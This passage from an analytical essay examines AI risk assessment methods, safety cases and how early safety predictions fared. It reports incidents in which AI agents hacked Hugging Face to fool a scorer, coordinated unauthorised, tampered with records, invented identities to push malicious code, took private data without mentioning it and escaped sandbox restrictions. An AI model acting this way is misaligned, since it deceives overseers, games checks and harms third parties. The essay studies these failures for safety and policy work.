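4. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card for whoever decides whether to go ahead.

For the chatbot that can give out instructions for making a poisonous gas, the forward search starts from its knowledge of chemistry. That knowledge is dangerous when it is good enough for the instructions to work, but also when it is flawed, since the chatbot might tell someone that two cleaning products are safe to mix when they aren't. The backward search starts from a poisoning and works back to what the poisoner needed. He needed chemicals as well as instructions, so assessors would also check whether the chatbot could help him buy them.

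The bands show the uncertainty in each estimate, but they widen quickly when assessors multiply them. Suppose the chatbot writes working instructions once in every one million to ten million uses. A filter misses between one in 10 and one in 100 of these outputs, and between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 recipients makes the gas. At a billion uses a day, the worst case is a poisoning every ten days and the best case is one every 27 years. A regulator could not use that range to decide whether the chatbot meets a strict limit.

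Some comparisons are still valid despite the uncertainty. A filter that misses half as many outputs halves the risk on this path, wherever in the range the true figure lies, as long as the filter doesn't affect the other steps. The written assumptions are also useful, because a critic who thinks far more recipients would make the gas can change that estimate and recalculate the risk. But the bands don't resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that forecasters disagree by factors of ten or more about AI catastrophes, so two teams could fill in the same workbook and reach very different report cards.

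Jackson and colleagues call this framework "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of their co-authors. Their survey of the field, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reaches much less confident conclusions. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced AI models calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art is.

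They compare two proposals for doing better. One is to build scenarios and estimate how likely and severe each would be. The other is to use a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Analysts can update the network after a new test or incident, and it can represent dependencies like the one that makes two reactor pumps fail together. But the network needs many estimates. If ten yes-or-no factors affect one event, a complete table for that event has 1,024 probabilities, and experts often struggle to estimate them reliably.

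Jackson and colleagues leave some questions open, including how to check such a model against reality. They want independent evaluators, different levels of disclosure for different audiences, and institutions that keep the models up to date. They limited their study to catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control, so it offers little direct help in estimating the harm from biased software.

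### Searching for unsafe interactions

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, needs no failure rates. Its users treat accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas describe the method in a 2018 handbook. Engineers use it in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to an imagined AI company. An AI agent that nobody fully trusts helps with research there and can read confidential code. Other programs and a human auditor check its work. Mylius went through STPA's four stages:

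1. He listed the losses the company wanted to avoid, such as the theft of its code, and chose one hazard from a list of 18: the agent sends confidential data to outsiders.
2. He drew a diagram of who or what controls what. It showed commands, such as an order to shut the agent down, and the information that comes back.
3. For each command, he considered four ways it could be unsafe. Someone fails to give it, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it in force for the wrong length of time.
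4. He took four of the resulting problems and worked out what might cause them.

In one of his scenarios, the staff notice that the agent is sending out data but delay the shutdown because the research is urgent and the security team can't overrule the research managers. In another, the agent persuades the auditor that suspicious work is harmless. In a third, a software bug causes a safeguard to fail, and nobody notices because nobody checks that it worked. No machine breaks in the first two scenarios, so a search for broken parts would miss them. Those two resemble the 737 MAX crashes, in which Boeing foresaw the fault but misjudged the crew's response.

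Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss. The evidence for this is weak, because he compared his results with a safety case sketch for the same setup that wasn't meant to be complete, so any careful second look might have added something. He doesn't claim that only STPA could find these causes. A better test would be to give the same AI system to several teams, some using STPA and some not, and compare what they found.

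The method doesn't have to take much staff time. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months looking for weaknesses in an online service. In hindsight, Google judged that finding these defects early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, the service was ordinary software rather than an AI system.

An analyst using STPA still has to know which parts of a system can influence which others. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of AI agents coordinated with one another. An analyst who assumed that the agents couldn't communicate would have drawn no arrows between them. STPA also gives no probabilities, so a company with a hundred scenarios needs another way to decide which to deal with first. It can begin with the scenarios that lead to the worst losses, but this brings back the problem of comparing a very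 bad, very unlikely outcome with a likely, milder one.

### Safety vocabulary without the discipline

Khlaaf thinks AI developers have adopted the language of safety engineering without much of the work behind it. Her main example is *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act on human goals and values. Many developers treat alignment as a kind of safety. To a safety engineer, it is a system requirement, a statement of what the system should do, and a system can do what its makers want and still hurt people.

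She illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. A system requirement might be that the car gets into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement would be that it never enters a lane if doing so would force other drivers to brake, speed up or swerve sharply. A car that always reached the correct lane by cutting off other drivers would meet the first requirement but violate the second.

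Khlaaf also objects to borrowing individual techniques without the process around them. Failure modes and effects analysis, for example, examines how each component of a machine might break. She considers it unsuitable for AI models because their failures come from their design and from how they interact with their surroundings. She recommends broader methods, such as the US military's system safety standard, along with a written description of where and how people will use the system. A hospital could then assess a model's use in summarising patient notes without assessing everything else the model can do.

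Her criticism of alignment is right about the definition, but alignment research can still help with safety. If a model ignores instructions, its makers can't rely on it to follow a safety rule. By November 2026, OpenAI at least was distinguishing alignment from safety. It wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relied heavily on isolating its models during research.

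Khlaaf's position also partly overlaps with that of Wisakanto and colleagues. In one example, she rates the severity of biased output as critical and its likelihood as between one in 1,000 and one in 10, a broad band like theirs. The main difference is that she wants developers to specify how the system will be used before they estimate anything.

A written description of how the system is used would not be enough if managers ignored the hazards it revealed. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that before most major disasters, people knew about the hazards but their organisations did not act. In the 1980s, operators and regulators discounted reports of incidents with a radiation machine called the Therac-25 because they were overconfident in it, and the machine killed or injured several patients. Boeing told regulators that a system on the 737 MAX had already worked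 well on a military tanker, although the two versions differed in important ways. An AI company makes a similar argument when it cites a model's good test scores in one setting as evidence that the model is safe in another.

Kroll and colleagues recommend that organisations have senior safety posts, review near misses seriously, record clearly who is responsible for what, and welcome staff who are habitually critical. Their evidence comes from disasters, so it can't show how often organisations were right to ignore a warning. But it suggests that a better list of hazards will achieve little at a company where nobody has the authority to stop a project.

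They also reject questions about risks from hypothetical future AI, which they say draw attention away from real systems, and they share the AI ethics community's suspicion of talk about superintelligence. But they want engineers to remove hazards before any harm has happened. Safety engineering gives little support to a rule that only demonstrated harms count.

### Safety cases for training AI models

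A safety case combines the results of these analyses in one argument. The idea comes from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models use such arguments to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release. "Safe enough" here means that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide what is unacceptable.

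OpenAI took up the idea after the Hugging Face attack. In August 2026 it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues such a run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). It described making this documentation a safety case as an "aspirational north star", and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

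OpenAI's guidelines call for evidence from developers about alignment, containment and monitoring. Someone has to write a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument, and senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, have to approve the argument. After a serious alert, the system can contact an on-call person and pause the run automatically, which would help with the delayed shutdown that Mylius describes. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, so a company could follow all of them and still have no safety case for releasing the model.

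A safety case for a training run might rest on three claims: the model will not try to escape, it could not get out if it tried, and people would notice and stop it in time if it got out. Each claim has some evidence behind it.

Behavioural tests support the claim that the model will not try, but they can miss rare attempts, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Developers can test containment by having their strongest models attack the sandbox. This finds holes but cannot prove that none remain, and in September an OpenAI agent got past the company's internet restrictions through a gap. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack and found that its new monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than 30 hours before the break-in.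 The designers already knew about that attack, so the result is weaker evidence that the system would catch a new one.

Combining the claims also requires evidence that their probabilities are independent. Suppose a model tries to escape in 1% of runs, succeeds in 1% of its attempts, and goes unnoticed in 1% of its escapes. If these probabilities are independent, one run in a million ends in an unnoticed escape. But a model skilled enough to escape may also be good at avoiding notice. If 20% of its escapes go unnoticed, the figure is one run in 50,000. A developer could check this only by studying successful escapes, which it hopes will be rare.

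Outsiders can test some of the claims. In November 2026 OpenAI made agreements with four organisations to assess its safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, planned to have six people work inside the company for four months. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims they would examine: that training did not reward models for working against the company, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that no model has attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Two of these claims are that something has not appeared. A search can disprove such a claim but never fully establish it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

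Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a developer may make its argument easier by defining the system's use too narrowly, and that one false claim can invalidate the whole case. thezvi doubts that even the full list in OpenAI's guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, but still thinks companies should follow it. That seems fair. A safety case written today can show which dangers a company looked for, what it found and who can stop the run, and it gives critics specific claims to attack. It can't support a claim that the chance of disaster is below one in 10,000, let alone one in a billion.

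### How much of the analogy holds

An analogy can be useful without being close. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern arms races, secrecy and international agreements, but one of the four groups she sorts them into covers safety regulation within countries. She found that writers often use the comparison for purposes that don't require the two technologies to be alike, such as explaining a strategic problem or warning against a policy that failed. For example, she reports that Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the American atomic bomb project and concluded that AI safety work should not wait until just before powerful AI arrives, because rivals would be close behind by then and leave little time for it.

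Estimating the probability of a failure requires data from closely similar systems. A pump's record helps predict failures in similar pumps under similar conditions, but AI developers have no equivalent record for a new model used by millions of people. Identifying hazards depends far less on such records. Mylius found a plausible reason for a delayed shutdown without knowing how often companies delay shutdowns, and a company can give its security team more authority without knowing that frequency either. Similarly, in nuclear power, the dangers that the Reactor Safety Study identified proved a better guide than its numerical estimates.

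The experience of older industries gives good reason to look for hazards in AI systems before anyone is hurt, but their methods do not yet produce trustworthy numbers for AI. That experience supports anticipatory work on systems that exist or that a company is about to build. It is less helpful for machines nobody has designed, because an analyst can't diagram their controls or say who will be in charge of them.

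Estimates of the risk of rare AI disasters could improve. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts to escape sandboxes and evade monitoring. An independent body could treat these as precursors to accidents, as American nuclear regulators do, and estimate how close each came to causing serious harm. It could also predict how often the next model will attempt something common, such as leaving its sandbox, and compare the prediction with the result. Repeated errors would be a good reason to distrust estimates of rare disasters, though accurate predictions about common failures would not prove those estimates right.

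## How well anticipation has done so far

Some early predictions about AI are old enough to check. After almost any accident, somebody can find an old warning that resembles it, so a prediction deserves credit only if it was published before the event, described a mechanism and could have turned out wrong.

The prediction "AI will cause serious accidents" gets no credit under this rule, because it includes no mechanism and no date by which it would be false. Experiments can fail the rule too. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by researchers at DeepMind, describes small game worlds in which the reward left out part of what the designers wanted. Learning programs collected the reward and did badly on the part it left out. The paper describes this failure as expected, because the programs had no way to deal with the omission. The experiment illustrates the problem clearly, but it could hardly have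 come out any other way, so it is weak evidence that the people who foresaw the result are good at prediction.

Nobody has compiled a full list of early predictions about AI, so nobody can calculate a success rate. People are also more likely to remember warnings that came true than ones that didn't. Individual cases can still show which kinds of prediction have been accurate.

### Cheating on a flawed measure

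In 2016 Amodei and colleagues described reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. They already had examples of programs that exploited glitches to win video games, and of a circuit that was supposed to keep time but turned into a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. They predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their surroundings grew more complex, and might become more severe in agents that work for long periods.

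Amodei and colleagues gave several reasons why an agent might earn a high reward without doing its task. A complicated system has more bugs, and some of those will affect the score. An agent sees only part of the world, so its designers have to reward imperfect signs of success. And a measure that normally tracks success may stop doing so when a system pursues it hard. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for using up cleaning products might pour bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues also expected that an agent would keep using any easy way it had found to get a high reward.

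The prediction about reward hacking could have been wrong. Amodei and colleagues considered the possibility that each bad measure is just one designer's mistake. If that were the whole problem, engineers might have made reward hacking rarer by learning to write better measures.

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack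 on Hugging Face, in which agents entered the company's production systems and downloaded private code.

The agents were told to use one specified flaw in each task and that any other approach would fail. But many of the tasks couldn't be solved that way. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI says more simply that the agents were trying to find the answers online.

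OpenAI calls the episode reward hacking. Its researchers reviewed the training records and found that cheating had increased during the training runs before the incident. In one case, OpenAI had asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. This is very close to the mechanism Amodei and colleagues described.

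Some of what happened doesn't fit the description in the 2016 paper, whose robot worked alone. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks because the results might help other agents cheat, which an agent pursuing only its own score would not do. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little of their working budget left and pressed them to take part. OpenAI suspects that this cooperation grew out of training its models to work in teams.

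The prediction was also vague. Amodei and colleagues did not say when or how fast reward hacking would become more common, and there is no yearly count since 2016 to check the claim against. They still deserve credit for describing the mechanism and for expecting it to matter more in complex agents.

The prediction did not prevent the attack either. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI's chronology shows agents leaving notes for one another in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found a new way to exchange messages.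 OpenAI had published work on reward hacking ten years earlier, but its staff did not recognise these events as early signs of a serious problem.

### The British tests

On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Its staff had given seven models a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in ten of those runs, agents went beyond the simulation and took 19 actions in total against real people or organisations on the internet.

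Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. That implies that Mythos 5 broke the limits in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the remaining five models in none of their 44. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

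Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI had not instructed it to avoid deception either, because it had wrongly predicted that models that had been through alignment training would not need such an instruction.

This incident fits the 2016 paper's description of side effects better than its description of reward hacking. The challenge measured the right thing, since an agent that found the protected data really had succeeded. But the goal covered one aspect of the world and left out everything else, including a stranger's software project. Amodei and colleagues expected this problem to grow as environments became more complex.

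Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, so the figure of ten in 122 isn't a failure rate for products on sale. The 19 actions also weren't independent, since most were part of one agent's sustained effort. AISI can't yet be certain when that agent understood it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

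### Bad security or bad training

Many experts read these incidents differently. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that systems in ExploitGym are built to get past internet restrictions and hack servers, so the fault was sloppiness at OpenAI rather than a "rogue" agent. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, told Live Science that people had relaxed the normal controls, measured success by whether the agent reached its objective, and underestimated how good it would be at finding unexpected routes. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that security researchers considered the attack noisy and old-fashioned and thought someone should have stopped it.

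Breakthrough Journal also lists impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing budgets as mistakes. It reports no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

These critics and the people who see a warning in the incidents agree on most of the facts. Breakthrough Journal even accepts that training had rewarded undetected cheating, which is the mechanism predicted in 2016. The two sides disagree about what would happen if companies built their tests properly. If bad set-up is the whole explanation, the behaviour should disappear once the tasks are solvable and the test environments are secure, but if training has taught the models a general tendency to get round limits, that tendency should appear in other settings.

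| Where to look | If bad set-up explains it | If training taught a tendency | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a proper solution | Agents keep to the limits | Some still break them | AISI saw violations in some runs where the agent had all it needed |
| Tasks that have nothing to do with hacking | No violations | Violations | OpenAI has disclosed several |
| Models from other companies | Few or none | Similar behaviour | Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the actions that AISI counted |
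| Models with normal product safeguards | Almost none | Fewer, but some | OpenAI measured a drop of more than a hundredfold |
| Models retrained so that cheating never pays, in the same bad set-up | No change | Far fewer | Outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation |

The cases that did not involve hacking tests are the most awkward for the critics. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), a Romanian report based on *Fortune*'s coverage, OpenAI had asked one model to look for public information. It entered an organisation's internal system, downloaded 147,451 rows of private data and did not mention this in its answer. A government website blocked another model, which kept trying until it had downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. A third used a stranger's cryptocurrency to pay for something it needed. OpenAI did not discover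 three of the four incidents it disclosed that week until August or September, although all had happened in June.

OpenAI's hundredfold drop supports the critics. The violation rate fell that much when OpenAI ran its models with the instructions and software that customers normally use, which suggests that violations are much rarer in ordinary products than in the tests. But the experiments were preliminary, OpenAI ran them itself, and a large drop can still leave many failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent breaks its limits in one test in 100 and one ordinary task in 10,000. If people gave agents a million ordinary tasks a day, there would still be a hundred violations a day.

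A direct test would be to retrain one of the models so that cheating never earned a reward, then put it back in the same badly built environment. Outsiders can't do this without OpenAI's help. Wijk and colleagues could not query the unreleased model that did most of the damage, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the records. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address its cause.

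The evidence so far suggests that the agents' behaviour came from a learned tendency, which bad set-up made much worse. Poor security explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them tried. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI reached a similar conclusion and blamed alignment as much as security. Breakthrough Journal's narrower point still stands, because the incidents of summer 2026 happened in training and testing and provide little evidence about how often released products misbehave.

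### A prediction that did not survive its test

Many researchers and officials have expected language models to help untrained people do dangerous biology. They had reason to, since leading models beat human experts on written tests about laboratory work. The prediction has a clear mechanism and can be proven wrong, and a group led by the research company Active Site tested it.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either only the internet or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google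 and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The people judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with language models and 12% of the internet group would complete the three central tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% (4 of 77) for those with language models and 6.6% (5 of 76) for the internet group.

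The forecasters were plainly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but their estimate of how much the models help may still be right. They expected language models to multiply the success rate by 2.25. The trial's best estimate was 0.79, but with only nine successes, its 95% range ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' figure. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

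Other results suggest a small benefit. Of the people with language models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, though chance could explain the difference. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

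The models were the best of mid-2025 and are now well out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The trial did not cover obtaining materials and equipment, and it did not test trained biologists, who can tell when a model's answer is wrong. It therefore counts against a specific forecast about novices and 2025 models, and shows that scores on written tests were a poor basis for that forecast. The trial is also a partial reply to the argument from evidence, because researchers measured an anticipated danger before it had hurt anyone.

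### Chatbots and their users' mental health

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversation with a Character.AI companion chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Both families sued. Raine's parents say ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling them. OpenAI denies it caused his death.

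In the same month that Raine died, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with almost anything they said, then withdrew it within days. The company said that it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and that this had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Some testers had felt something was off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

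It is hard to say how many people chatbots have harmed. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some. In a four-week trial with 981 people, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier at the end. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more.

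Long-range research had anticipated the mechanism. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that designers who cannot check every result will rely on signals that are easier to check. One of their examples was a cleaning robot judged by whether the user seems happy on seeing the office. Such a robot would learn to please people rather than to clean. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic found that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them.

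Long-range researchers mostly did not study how flattery affects lonely or delusional users. They tended to treat it as a problem of honesty, or as an early sign that capable systems might mislead the people who supervise them. Silva and Oduro found that only 11% of safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, which suggests how such a gap could persist. The usual tests would not have helped much, because they score single answers and this kind of harm can build up over months. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

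Other people had seen the danger to users much earlier. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was shocked by how quickly people confided in it. In 1976 he wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". A 2021 list of language model risks by DeepMind researchers included the risk that users who think of a chatbot as human might rely on it too much. But few people tested these warnings in experiments on users before the deaths. Families, lawyers and journalists did most to expose the harm, which is a point in favour of starting from demonstrated harms.

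### Large-scale loss of control

The most serious prediction is that people will permanently lose control of AI systems on a large scale. This has not happened, but that is weak evidence either way because the prediction concerns systems more capable than today's.

Some people think the predicted loss of control has begun on a small scale. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that OpenAI's agents took over a large part of the company's computing infrastructure. The same article describes a United Nations scientific panel's report that defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In July OpenAI failed to constrain its agents, and did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the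 attack on Hugging Face ended. But once its staff understood what was happening, they began to contain it within a day or so.

The incidents include some, but not all, of the steps described by people who fear a large-scale loss of control, such as getting past restrictions, cooperating and hiding evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that when agents in the July attack tampered with their own records, they were always trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. The agent in AISI's test did try to deceive people, but it was trying to get a solution to its challenge. Neither report found signs of a plan to gain lasting power. One of the investigators still called the July attack "a major warning shot" in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, and added that it might be the last one.

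How much the incidents should change someone's mind depends on how she interprets them. Suppose she initially gives a large-scale loss of control a 10% chance. If she thinks such incidents were 90% likely in a world heading for that outcome and 60% likely in any other world, because companies are careless everywhere, she should raise her estimate to about 14%. If she thinks they were only 10% likely in any other world, she should raise it to 50%. These numbers are invented, but differences in such assumptions explain why two reasonable people can read the same reports and reach very different estimates.

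The prediction that "some day people will lose control of AI" can never be proven wrong, so it can't get credit under the scoring rule either. Its supporters could publish shorter-term predictions that can be proven wrong, such as how often next year's agents will try to avoid being switched off when their task gives them no reason to.

### Whether early research proved useful

Researchers can predict a danger correctly and still produce nothing that helps with it. The best example of early safety research that did get used is learning from human preferences. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues suggested training a second model to predict what reward a person would give, so that people would have to judge only a small share of a system's behaviour, and proposed trying this on old video games. In 2017 two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, did so with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. People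 chose the better of two short clips, a model learned to predict their choices, and a program trained on those predictions. With about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip that nobody had known how to describe in a formula.

OpenAI was applying the method to language models by 2019, and in 2022 it reported using human preferences to train them to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT used nearly the same training, and the method became standard across the industry. If the research had begun only when chatbots started causing trouble, developers would have had no such method ready. The five years from experiment to product are also longer than the delay of a couple of years that Ord had in mind when he doubted how much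 serial depth matters.

This success has three caveats. The method made chatbots far more useful, so companies had a commercial reason to develop it and might well have done so without any interest in safety. It probably also sped up the race to build more capable systems, the side effect that Hendrycks and Mazeika warn about. And it replaced one flawed measure with another. In the 2017 experiments, a robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to succeed. The flattering version of ChatGPT had a similar fault.

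Progress on reward hacking itself has been slower. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, still traces the problem to poor models of what people want and to unreliable feedback. One remedy it lists is a reward system that actively looks for ways the AI might be cheating, which Amodei and colleagues had suggested eight years earlier.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, thought that nobody could make a very capable AI safe without first understanding reasoning and decision-making in general. They worked instead on mathematical questions that did not depend on any existing system, such as how a reasoner should make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about, and how to design an agent that would not resist being switched off. In 2016 they published a way to assign sensible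 probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Other theorists admired it, but it needs far too much computation for practical use.

In 2017 MIRI started another line of research, which it kept mostly secret, and in 2020 it reported that this research had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research, because it considered research very unlikely to solve the problem in time. Its theoretical team left later that year. The arrival of language models did not make the theory obsolete, as it might have made work on a particular design, but no AI company has built a working safeguard from the theory.

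MIRI's leaders would say that they found out how hard the problem is, and that training on human preferences will stop working once AI systems are much more capable than the people who judge them. They may be right about the second point, which is still an untested prediction. But so far, research that people could try on a simple program within a year has been much more useful than research that had to wait for a theory. The researchers who taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for example, were working on a long-term problem but could measure a result the same afternoon.

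## How much evidence to require before acting

Some anticipated failures have happened and others have not, and it was hard to tell in advance which would. Governments and companies still have to decide how much evidence to require before they pay for safeguards.

### The dilemma in its 2026 form

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the choice between acting early and waiting for more evidence the "evidence dilemma". They write that AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

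The 2025 edition described the danger of acting early more mildly, as the chance that measures would prove "ineffective or unnecessary". It also warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce a risk in time. The 2026 edition puts more emphasis on how slowly evidence arrives. Tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in use, companies keep much of what they know to themselves, and major laws take years to pass while the best systems improve from month to month. Bengio and his co-authors make no policy recommendations and leave the choice to governments.

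Their own report shows how quickly evidence can go out of date. It covers research published before December 2025 and concludes that AI systems then lacked the capabilities to escape human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI regained control, so the attack did not contradict that conclusion, but a minister who consulted the report that month would have been reading about older models.

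### Who holds the evidence

In September 2024, seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University published *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy*. They wrote that the evidence for AI's risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They feared that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

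The call came during a fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that month and said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. The newsletter Transformer pointed out that many people calling for evidence-based policy opposed the bill and doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, so their call sounded like advice to leave catastrophic risks alone until more evidence emerged.

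Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that policy needs evidence. But they argue that the existing evidence is skewed, partly because companies control it, and that demanding too much evidence before acting makes further evidence harder to obtain. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it, so other researchers could not learn from the mistake.

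Companies also have a legal reason not to create evidence. Casper and his colleagues quote advice warning businesses that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design fault, the email may help someone who later sues the company. A company that investigates a hazard and records its findings therefore takes on a legal risk that a competitor avoids by not investigating.

Companies influence university research too. A 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, cited in AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen*, found that 88% of the AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. This affects which questions the faculty have money to study, but it doesn't show that their results are wrong. Casper and his co-writers add that five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 call, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that the article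 did not list. Readers should have known about the undisclosed ties, but these don't settle whether the proposed standard is good.

Casper and his colleagues' main proposal is that the evidence required for a rule should depend on what the rule does. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as when a food regulator bans an ingredient, while *process* rules govern how developers go about it, as when the regulator requires a nutrition label. Limited understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing information.

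They list fifteen measures of this kind, including registering the largest models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reporting. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine as of February 2025. The United States, Britain and Canada had each adopted one, a government institute that studies AI risks.

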